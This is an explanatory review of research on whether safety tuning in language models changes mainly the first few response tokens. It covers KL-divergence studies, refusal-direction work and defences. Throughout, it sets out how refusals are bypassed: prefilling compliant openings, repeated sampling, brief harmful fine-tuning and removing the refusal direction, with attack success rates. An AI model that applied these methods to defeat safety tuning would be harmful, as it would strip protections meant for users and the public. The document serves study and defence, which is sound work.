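# Do safety-tuned language models hold back content only at the start and end of their responses?

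## How safety-tuned models write a response, and the question about its two ends

Safety tuning is the stage of a language model's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. Nearly every company that releases a chat assistant applies some form of it. A safety-tuned model (many papers say "aligned model") usually refuses a dangerous request in its first few words. If the request is only risky, the model may open with a caveat, answer the question, and finish with a warning or a suggestion to see a professional.

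The first half of this pattern is easy to document. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two small open models on 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Responses that mix a caveat with real help are harder to count. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), an evaluation of how models handle questions related to eating disorders, found few such responses. In these, the model began with a warning or a recommendation to consult a specialist, then gave practical dietary advice, much of it unsafe.

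Cases like these also raise the question of whether safety training changes only the opening of an ordinary refusal, or also what the model would write after it. If only the opening changes, anything that gets the model past its first sentence will release the full answer, and the refusal will stop only people who don't try to get around it.

Here, the opening of a response means its first few tokens, the body is the substance after them, and the closing is the last sentence or paragraph. Researchers have measured openings in detail but have barely measured closings, and nobody seems to have followed single responses from the first refusal to the final warning.

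### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes in the user's request and its own response so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

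Withheld content is intact, if at all, only in the sense that the model would have written it had the first tokens been different. A model that has just written "I cannot" has no finished answer stored anywhere. Most experiments on this subject try to find out what the model would have written after a different start.

Language models continue a sequence of tokens whether or not they are trained for chat, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation explains. A chat template converts the conversation into one long sequence, with control tokens that show who is speaking. In many formats, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the response starts at the next token. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead. The "start of the response", where refusals cluster, is therefore a position in the sequence that the template has labelled.

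Because the model only continues a sequence, someone else can write the first tokens of its response, a technique called prefilling. Nothing in the sequence shows which tokens the model chose and which it received. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presented prefilling to developers as a way to skip a preamble and go straight to structured data, or to keep a character consistent in role-play, although Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models return an error when a developer tries it. For researchers, it is the most direct way to change the opening without changing the request. It can also get around refusals, so it appears in some papers as an experiment and in others as an attack.

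### How tuning changes a base model

A base model has only learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and it makes a poor assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists its typical failings: it repeats the question, invents further questions, or adds background instead of answering. Developers mostly use two methods to turn a base model into an assistant and make it safe.

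In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with good responses and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that each token of the written response becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The standard training objective adds up the error over every token, so in principle the model learns from the whole response. But the example responses follow conventions about what comes first, and these account for some of the pattern in what the model writes. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) summarises the Llama 2 guideline as addressing immediate safety concerns first and then explaining the potential risks to the user. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) includes a stricter set of rules for rewriting responses to harmful requests: every response must begin with a refusal, any refusal that appears later must move to the front, and an explanation of at least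 two sentences must follow. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) attributes this order to human habit, because people who turn down a request tend to do so at once, and the training data reflect this.

Preference training uses comparisons, each consisting of a request, two candidate responses and a label for the better one. *Mission Impossible* (2024) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three phases. Developers first do supervised fine-tuning, then use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores responses, and finally have the language model write responses and adjust its weights to favor those that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and, in a single training stage, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks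 and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) describes DPO as a lighter and more stable substitute that was increasingly used in safety work.

Both methods keep the tuned model close to where it started. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the fine-tuned starting model as a safeguard, because the optimised model is penalised for drifting too far from it. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token* lists this penalty among the reasons why tuning might act mainly on early tokens. If changing the first word is enough to turn the whole response into a refusal, tuning can produce refusals with little penalty by changing only that word. This argument concerns what training favours, and measurements are needed to tell whether real models learned this solution.

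### Comparing two models position by position

The usual measure is per-token KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Researchers feed the same text to the tuned model and to its base model, stop at each position, and compare the two sets of probabilities for the next token. Where *p* is the tuned model's probability for a token and *q* is the base model's, the divergence at that position is

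KL = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they part.

In a simplified example, only two tokens are possible at each position. At the first position of a response to a harmful request, the tuned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95 and "Here" 0.05, while the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80. "Sorry" contributes 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.20), about 1.48, to the divergence, and "Here" contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80), about −0.14. The total is about 1.34 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At a later position, the tuned model is split 0.52 to 0.48 between two words and the base model 0.50 to 0.50. The divergence there is about 0.0008 nats, well over a thousand times smaller, and it would be hard to tell from that position alone that the model had been tuned.

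Qi and colleagues use the term shallow safety alignment for tuning that changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few response tokens. They measured this pattern in Llama and Gemma models, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treated it as a known property of current models.

These curves depend on the direction in which KL divergence is measured and, more importantly, on the choice of text. KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two models in the first example gives about 1.91 instead of 1.34. Lin and colleagues used the tuned model's own responses, mostly to everyday requests, so their results show where tuning affects normal use. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5, text that the tuned models would almost never produce unprompted. Their curve therefore shows whether a tuned model that is already partway into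 a harmful answer still turns away from it. A low value on either curve means only that the two models would continue that text in much the same way, and doesn't show what happens inside them.

### Counting refusals and harmful answers

Other studies examine the finished text instead of the probabilities. Their standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a tested method gets a response judged harmful. A program, usually another language model, judges each response. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4.

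How a study labels refusals can decide what it finds about the start and end of a response. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes two labelling rules. The first marks a response as a refusal if it contains any of a list of stock phrases, which includes the expected apologies but also "illegal", "unethical" and "not recommended". The second asks a language model whether the response declined instead of giving a substantive answer, and instructs it not to count added caveats or disclaimers as refusal. A complete answer whose last line notes that the activity may be illegal therefore counts as a refusal under the first rule but as compliance under the second.

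Studies show the same disagreement when judging harm. *Do-Not-Answer* counts general advice with suitable disclaimers as a safe response type. *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, still labels an answer with a warning as harmful, because users may ignore the warning or see it as a formality. The second approach is better for testing whether the body of a response remains intact when a model adds caveats, because a scoring rule that treats the caveats as decisive assumes the answer. Phrase matching can also misclassify a closing warning as a refusal at the start.

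### Three things people call a filter

Much of the confusion about guarded content comes from the word "filter", which covers at least three different arrangements.

The most literal way to hold back content is a separate program that screens what the user types or what the model writes, and can withdraw text after the fact. Many people first saw one in the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025, Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune, in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, that when a user asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, the app started to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed a line saying that the subject was beyond its scope. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent 80 sensitive questions, each in English and in two forms of written Chinese, to DeepSeek and four other services, and intercepted the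 traffic between server and browser. They report in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) that 62.2% of the blocks they recorded at DeepSeek came at the output stage, after the service had begun to send a response. The cut-off text was on average nearly as long as a full response. In this arrangement the content is intact but guarded, because the model has written it and a separate program has removed it.

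A second meaning is a change in output probabilities at a few positions. One set of weights produces the whole response, with no outside program and no deleted text. Tuning has made a refusal far more likely at the start but has left later positions much as they were in the base model. The guard is then a tendency to begin with a refusal, and if the response begins differently, the rest of it changes too.

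The word can also mean a change in the model's internal computation, in how it represents a request and uses that representation to choose a token. Researchers look for such changes in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes at each step, rather than in the text or the output probabilities.

DeepSeek's R1 model had both trained-in suppression and a program around it that deleted content. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the downloadable version, which runs without the company's app, so the app could not have deleted anything. They assembled about 10,030 English prompts on topics sensitive in China that R1 suppressed, after removing any that three comparison models had flagged as unsafe. Only 2.7% of the suppressed responses were explicit refusals. In the other 97.3%, a standardised, positive statement about China replaced the body of the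 answer.

Even the shallowest tuning that changes a model's output probabilities also changes some of its computation, because any shift in output comes from a shift in the weights. A model may also represent a request as harmful from the first token to the last, while that representation affects the output only at the opening. People disagree about how far the internal change extends, and whether it still affects the body of a response once the opening has complied instead of refusing.

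### What people noticed in 2023

Researchers suspected that safety tuning was a thin layer before they measured it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives, where a model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals. The other is mismatched generalization, where safety training does not reach some area in which the model is capable. Neither idea is about position in the response, but competing objectives suggests why the opening would matter so much. Once a response has begun as a helpful answer, the model's tendency to write coherent text conflicts with its tendency to refuse.

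People who ran Llama 2 on their own computers that year had a simpler version of the same idea. They noticed that the model tended to finish an answer once it appeared to have started one, and guessed that next-word prediction lies much deeper in the model than the safety tuning added afterwards. They based this guess on a handful of trials, without measurements. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) has since given a formal account based on the same tendency.

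In December 2023, Lin and colleagues compared a tuned model's token choices with those of its base model across 1,000 requests. The token that the tuned model chose was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that tuning had shifted most were largely matters of style and safety. They included words from both ends of a response, such as "Thank" and "sorry", which open it, and "Remember", which introduces a reminder to the user near the end. Such reminders need not be about safety, but many safety warnings appear in them.

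In the same paper, the average divergence between base and tuned models falls as the response goes on. This is weaker evidence against a special role for the closing than it seems, because the averages align responses by distance from the first token, and responses differ in length. The end of one response is therefore averaged with the middle of another. If divergence rose sharply in the last line of each response, the rise would spread across hundreds of positions and barely show in the curve.

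## The case that safety tuning mainly changes the first few words

If safety tuning acts mainly on the opening words, an untuned model should become much safer when someone begins its response with a refusal, and a tuned model should produce harmful text once something gets it past the first few words. Qi and colleagues found both effects in 2024 in experiments on small Llama-2 and Gemma models. Their results are still the main evidence for the view that tuning leaves most of the response unchanged.

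### Writing the refusal for an untuned model

The tuned Llama-2 model almost always began its response to a harmful request with one of two stock phrases. To test the effect of such phrases alone, Qi and colleagues gave the base models the same harmful instructions and prefilled each response with a refusal. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening fixed in advance | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
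|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the Llama-2 base model's response with "I cannot" lowers its rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 16.4%. The longest apology lowers it to 2.1%, the same rate as the safety-tuned Gemma model when it writes its own opening. The base models were never taught to refuse, but their training text contains many passages in which people apologise, say they cannot do something, and seldom go on to do it. Safety tuning therefore only has to teach a model when to start a refusal, since the model can already write the rest. Qi and colleagues call this a safety shortcut.

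The experiment shows that the shortcut exists, but not that real tuning uses it. It also leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is telling harmful requests from innocent ones. The experimenters already knew that the requests were harmful, so the base model didn't have to work this out. With "I cannot" fixed at the start, it would presumably have refused a request for a cake recipe too. A tuned model needs more than a stock phrase, because it has to decide which requests to refuse before it starts a refusal.

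The tuned Llama-2 model gave no harmful responses after any of these openings, whereas the base model gave them in 16.4% of cases after "I cannot". So tuning has some effect on the text that follows a refusal, at least when the refusal is only two words long.

### Where the tuned and untuned models differ

Per-token KL divergence between the tuned and base models is more direct evidence of what tuning changed. For both Llama and Gemma, Qi and colleagues found that the divergence on harmful answers was much higher over the first few tokens than later, and concluded that most of the change from tuning occurs there. One likely reason is that training examples almost never show a refusal after the start of a harmful answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* derives the same concentration in the early tokens from the weak effect of later tokens on the weights during training.

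Some of that early peak may have nothing to do with safety. Lin and colleagues found a similar peak on mostly everyday requests, where there was little to refuse. Chat training also changes how responses begin, because assistants often open with phrases like "Thank you for reaching out" or "Here are some", and base models usually don't. Comparing a chat model with its base model therefore measures both kinds of change.

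*ShallowDefend* shows that the pattern of divergence depends heavily on the model chosen for comparison. Its method trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. The trained model's divergence from the base model, which starts to answer immediately, is high from the first token onward. Its divergence from an unaligned model that also delays its decision builds up during the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Comparing two ordinary chat models that differed only in their safety tuning would also separate the effects of safety from those of style.

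Qi and colleagues also warn that KL divergence measures how much two models differ, but not whether the tuned one is safer. When they retrained a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, its divergence later in the response rose, but they still had to test it against attacks to learn whether it had become safer.

Later studies have confirmed that tuning has less effect later in the response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counted, at each position, the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. The count falls as the response goes on, in line with the KL curves. But these tokens include harmless words of style and structure, so tuning shifted probabilities across the whole vocabulary rather than only lowering those of a few dangerous words.

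The early peak is also not inevitable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method that trains reasoning models to use their reasoning for safety, produced high divergence throughout responses to harmful requests and very low divergence on general requests.

### An answer blocked at its first token

A short calculation shows how a model with protection only at the opening can look perfectly safe. The probability that a model writes a particular harmful answer is the probability of its first token, multiplied by the probability of everything after that token once it is in place:

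P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Qi and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which tuning has reduced the probability of an answer's first token to 0, while the probability of the rest given that token is still 1. The model then never writes the answer, however often someone asks. But if the first token comes from somewhere else, the model is certain to write the rest, which is the clearest sense in which withheld content could be intact.

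Real models are less extreme, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model starts to comply with 80% of harmful requests and finishes a harmful answer in 90% of those cases, so it answers 72% of harmful requests. One developer's tuning cuts the starting rate to 1% and leaves the finishing rate at 90%, which brings harmful answers down to 0.9%. Another developer's tuning cuts the starting rate to 10% and the finishing rate to 9%, which also gives 0.9%.

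These two models get the same score on a test that counts harmful responses to plain requests. But if someone supplies a compliant opening (prefilling), the first model finishes a harmful answer 90% of the time and the second 9%. This is why so much of the research uses prefilling.

### Getting past the opening

Qi and colleagues prefilled the tuned models' responses with the first few tokens of each harmful answer in their collection. Without prefilling, the models almost never produced harmful output. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

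Most of the rise comes within the first five tokens, and going from 20 to 40 tokens adds almost nothing. There is no sign here that a longer stretch of harmful text makes the model more likely to stop, though it should if tuning had taught the model to stop whenever its own output became harmful.

Even so, 43% of responses were not harmful with 40 tokens in place. In some of these, safety tuning may have prevented harmful output later in the response. Others may have had other causes, since the base model, which had no safety tuning, gave harmful output for only 68.6% of the instructions when it wrote its own opening.

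The result also has two possible explanations. Tuning may have left the later positions unchanged, so that nothing there makes a refusal more likely. Or the model may still have some tendency to refuse, but one too weak to stop an answer it has already started. Attack success rates alone can't distinguish between the two.

Qi and colleagues trace several other kinds of attack to the same weakness, including one that samples repeatedly, under varied settings, until a response begins without a refusal. It succeeded for 54.9% of the instructions on Llama-2-7B-Chat. This is weaker evidence about where in a response the protection lies, because small chances add up over many attempts wherever it is. Both of the invented models above have a 0.9% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, so each has about a 60% chance of giving at least one in 100 attempts.

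### Undoing the tuning in six steps

Further training can remove safety tuning quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They then looked at which positions the training had affected. The tuned model began with much larger errors on the first few tokens of the harmful answers than on later ones. This further supports their view, because it means the model could already predict the later parts of a harmful answer fairly well. Larger errors produce larger corrections, so after a few updates the model's predictions had changed most at the start of the response.

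If safety behaviour depends on the opening of a response, limiting changes to the opening during further training should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this by penalising changes to the first five tokens heavily and changes to later tokens lightly. After training on harmful examples, attack success was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. Ordinary training on harmless summaries of conversations raised attack success to 23.4%, and the penalty kept it to 3.2%.

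These experiments are good evidence that the opening of a response decides the outcome. They provide less evidence about later positions, because a model that still opens with a refusal rarely reaches a point where later protection would matter.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a similar idea to particular tokens instead of positions. It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on harmful questions, finds the tokens on which the two models' confidence differs most, and constrains those tokens during later training.

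### Refusals that begin with the same word

In *One Trigger Token Is Enough*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests and recorded the first tokens of its refusals, which they call safety trigger tokens. Every refusal started with "I", followed by "cannot fulfill" in 96% of cases and "apologize" in the other 4%.

Gu and colleagues then tested four existing defences against jailbreaks, which work in quite different ways. One adds a safety reminder to the request, and another breaks the request's text into different tokens. With each defence, at least 96% of the model's refusals still began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They conclude that the defences succeed by bringing back the opening that the model had already learned.

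Their own defence, based on this, collects a model's refusals, counts how often each first token occurs, and draws the first token of every later response from that list, whether or not the request is harmful. The model generates the rest of the response.

The effect was large on Vicuna-7B, a tuned model. Eight jailbreak methods had succeeded on it between 16% and 100% of the time. With the first token fixed, seven succeeded at most 6% of the time, though the eighth still succeeded 46%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resisted most methods anyway, one method succeeded 8% of the time and the rest never did. These rates come from searching the responses for stock refusal phrases, but GPT-4's ratings of harmfulness mostly moved in the same direction.

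For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the single token is "I", which isn't a refusal because the response can continue with either "cannot" or "recommend". The model remained useful on harmless requests, with its average quality rating falling only from 4.11 to 4.05 out of 5. It must therefore still have been distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones after the first token was in place, so that token doesn't contain all of the model's safety training.

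This fits the view that tuning acts on the first few tokens, provided it acts on more than just the first one. It also fits the view that the model has already classified the request as harmful and can refuse after any opening that a refusal could follow.

### The wider claim that tuning mostly changes style

Similar ideas about tuning in general predate the work on refusals. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced a capable assistant by training a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and responses, without reinforcement learning.

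*LIMA* explains this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with users. If that is right, a few examples should be enough for tuning. The hypothesis does not specifically address refusals or where in a response the changes should fall.

Lin and colleagues gave this idea more direct support later in 2023, when they found that the token a tuned model chose was usually the one its base model ranked first. They called these positions unshifted. They called a position marginal if the base model ranked the token second or third, and shifted if it ranked the token lower. Only about 8% of positions were shifted, though the paper gives a range of 5% to 7% across three pairs of models.

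Factual content was mostly at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, these included the breed's name, its weight and its length.

Such percentages count every position equally, regardless of its importance. Suppose a tuned model writes "I cannot" where its base model would have written "Here is", and continues the refusal for another 298 tokens. Given that opening, the base model may well predict every remaining token. The two models would then agree at over 99% of positions, even though the tuned model refused a request that the base model would have answered.

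Lin and colleagues also made base models behave like assistants without changing their weights, by placing general instructions and three worked examples before each request. Each example began by affirming the question, then gave details, and closed with a summary that included safety disclaimers. With this prompt, base models matched or outperformed Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat on a set of 1,000 varied requests. A base model can evidently reproduce the structure of an assistant's response, including the caveats at the end, from instructions and a few examples.

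In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) extended the comparison to larger models. They let a base model write, and had a much smaller tuned model supply a word wherever the base model gave no token a high probability. This changed about 10% of the tokens. It raised the Llama-2-70b base model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 33.8 to 57.9, slightly above its tuned version's 56.7. The combination also did about as well as tuned models on safety-critical requests. But the small model can supply words at any point in the response, so the experiment is better evidence that tuning changes few tokens than that those tokens come first.

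### Whether the base model could have written the same answer

A tuned model might still include content in the body of its response that the base model would not have written. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) examined this with two sets of open-ended questions and found that a single tuned response was usually longer and combined points that the base model made only over several attempts. The content missing from the tuned response was mostly unhelpful.

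In their example, a user asks what medicine to take for a cold. The tuned model ends by reminding the user that antibiotics don't work on viruses and recommending a healthcare provider if symptoms persist. One of the base model's answers also warns against unnecessary antibiotics, so at least in this case, the model could already produce part of the closing caution before tuning.

Lake and colleagues then tried to recreate the tuned responses with the base model. Their most successful approach was to give it worked examples and a short summary of the desired response. They measured how many word stems two responses shared, and took the best of five attempts. On 50 questions from community forums, the overlap with Llama 2 Chat's responses was 0.33 for the base model and 0.34 for other responses from Llama 2 Chat itself. On 434 questions about controversial subjects, the figures were 0.31 and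 0.36.

This is good evidence that a base model can produce most of what a tuned model writes. It is weaker evidence about what a base model would write without help, because the model was given a summary of what to include. The base models had only 7 billion parameters, and the questions were not harmful requests, where the purpose of tuning is to keep certain content out of the response.

Other work suggests that the hypothesis fits safety better than some other abilities. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of tuning that amounts to restyling. This part accounted for a large share of the effect on safety and on avoiding toxic language, while tasks that required reasoning and understanding context relied on deeper changes. Tuning had added the most at the first positions in a response. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025)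 similarly concludes that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier findings implied.

Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that achieves a given score when it has access to the model. This length includes any training data, weight changes or prompts that the program needs.

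The tests covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. On some of these tasks, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training, which means any tuning after pretraining, cut that by several orders of magnitude. On this account, tuning matters a great deal even if it adds little knowledge, because it makes existing abilities much easier to reach.

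The measure used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues could apply to safety, which they did not test. If five prefilled tokens are enough to get a harmful answer from a tuned model, the program that recovers the answer is very short.

The most recent qualification comes from *Represented but misread* (2026), according to which the hypothesis holds for how models represent a text but not for the model as a whole. In some models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, post-training reduced the information available at the position where the model gives its answer. Tuning can therefore change how a model uses its representation of a text while leaving the representation much the same.

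### How far the evidence applies to newer models

Nearly all the direct evidence about refusals comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024. Larger or more recent models may have learned something different, and their developers may have trained them specifically to recover from a harmful opening.

The weakness persists. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that all 50 downloadable models they tested were susceptible to prefilling. As with Llama-2, this result doesn't show whether tuning left the later positions untouched or whether a weaker tendency to refuse remains there.

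Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer support prefilling, so researchers who use them through Anthropic's developer interface cannot repeat the prefilling test. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* attributes this change to better instruction following, which has made most uses of prefilling unnecessary, rather than to safety.

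## The case that safety tuning changes what happens inside the model

Prefilling shows how a model continues an opening that someone else wrote. Researchers study why the model would have opened with a refusal by reading, and sometimes changing, the numbers it computes while it processes the request. In these numbers they have found signals that separate harmful requests from harmless ones before the response begins, and they have switched refusals on and off by altering those signals. On this view, the outcome is largely settled by the time the model writes "I cannot", and the opening only reveals it.

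### Activations and layers

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for the last token of a request can reflect the whole request. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the list, and its values as it passes through the layers are the model's activations. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

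The last token before a response begins is the end of the chat template, so whatever makes a refusal likely must be present in the activations there. *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for studying dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gave the token "I" a score of 0.95 as the first word of its response to harmful requests. Its predictions for harmless requests were spread more evenly.

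Researchers can also convert the activations from an earlier layer into token predictions, as if the model had stopped at that layer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) did this for 17 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model from Alibaba. The word "sorry" was never the top prediction before layer 22, but it was in all 17 cases by layer 23. According to the paper, this doesn't show at what point the refusal is determined.

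Tuning that affected only the first word of a response would still change some of the computation that produces it, so an early prediction of "sorry" is not enough to show a deeper change. That requires evidence that the activations carry information about the request that is more general than a prediction of the next word, and that changing this information changes whether the model refuses.

### The refusal direction

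In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported evidence of this kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They ran chat models on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activations at the template tokens just before the response, and averaged each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

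Suppose a layer produced only two numbers for each token. If harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number would separate the two sets. A new request with a high first number would resemble the harmful ones. In a real model, the direction combines thousands of numbers but works the same way.

The calculation gives a different direction for each layer and token position, and Arditi and colleagues chose the one that worked best. For four Qwen models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the best direction came from the last token before the response, at a layer between 53% and 78% of the way through the model. The signal was therefore present with at least a fifth of the layers still to run.

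Removing the direction from the activations of 13 chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. These effects show that the direction helps cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

The removal test covered every token, including those in the response, so it shows that the direction matters somewhere but not whether it still matters after the response's opening.

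Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted eleven directions that could each make a model refuse. They tended to produce different kinds of refusal, such as one that cites the model's inability to act. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) attributes weaker refusal on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects to the answer format rather than the subject matter, so the refusal signal evidently reflects more than whether a topic is dangerous.

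### Recognising harm without refusing

The usual way of finding the refusal direction leaves it unclear what the direction represents. A tuned model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a difference in its activations between the two sets could reflect the harmfulness of the request, the upcoming refusal, or both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by studying a model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had answered and harmless ones it had refused. They compared the activations for these requests with those for ordinary cases, at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template that follows it.

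| Request | At the end of the request, it resembled | At the end of the template, it resembled |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, but still before the response began, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request were missing, which suggests that the refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

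Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. They compared it with the refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Llama 2, the similarity was only about 0.1. But adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so they couldn't tell from refusals alone whether the two had different effects.

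They therefore asked models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Normally, a model answered "No" for a request about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, a model normally answered "Certainly". Reversing the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

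The last of these results is hard to reconcile with the view that the refusal direction represents a judgement about the request. Adding the direction made the model answer "No" when asked whether making a bomb could cause harm, presumably because "No" is also a way to refuse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers words that express refusal, and that the harmfulness direction affects how the model classifies the request. The refusal direction looks much more like preparation for an opening phrase than the harmfulness direction does.

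The harm signal can also remain after a model stops refusing. When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the signal barely changed. The researchers used it to build a detector for harmful requests that had got past a model's refusals. For requests disguised by persuasion techniques, the detector was 75% accurate on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to screen for harm.

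Other groups have found a similar separation. *HARC* (2026) treats harmfulness and refusal as separate directions, and reports that successful jailbreaks suppress both before the response begins. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the two were partly distinct over longer conversations and that the harm signal was easier to detect.

The separation between the harm and refusal signals has limits. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that in Google's Gemma-4-31B, both signals were weak on many of the harmful requests that the model answered. For those requests, the problem began with the model's classification rather than a failure to act on it. Zhao and colleagues' main experiments also measured the harm signal at the end of the request, before the model responded, so they don't show whether the signal stays strong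 through the body of a harmful answer.

### Tuning that leaves old abilities in place

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, tuning might have changed its internal computation without removing its earlier abilities. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 tracked such changes in more detail than is usually possible with a commercial assistant.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models and simple tasks, such as counting how often a letter appears in a string. They knew exactly which ability a model had started with, so they could look for it after further training seemed to have removed it. They tested whether the activations still contained the relevant information, and whether deleting parts of the network restored the old behaviour.

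They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying ability. It usually added a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, that changed how the model used the ability. A little more training on a related task quickly revived the original behaviour. This resembles how quickly Qi and colleagues undid safety tuning in Llama 2, but these tasks had nothing to do with harm, and most of the models were far smaller than a chat assistant.

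Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to safety in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce less toxic text. Before training, they had found parts of its MLP weights that made toxic words more likely. DPO left those parts almost unchanged but made many small adjustments elsewhere, which shifted the activations so that the toxic parts were triggered less often. Lee and colleagues made the model toxic again by strengthening a few of those parts.

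The GPT-2 model was continuing text, so it had no request to refuse at the start. Training made toxic words less likely throughout the text. Tuning can therefore leave an ability intact and still suppress it beyond the first few tokens.

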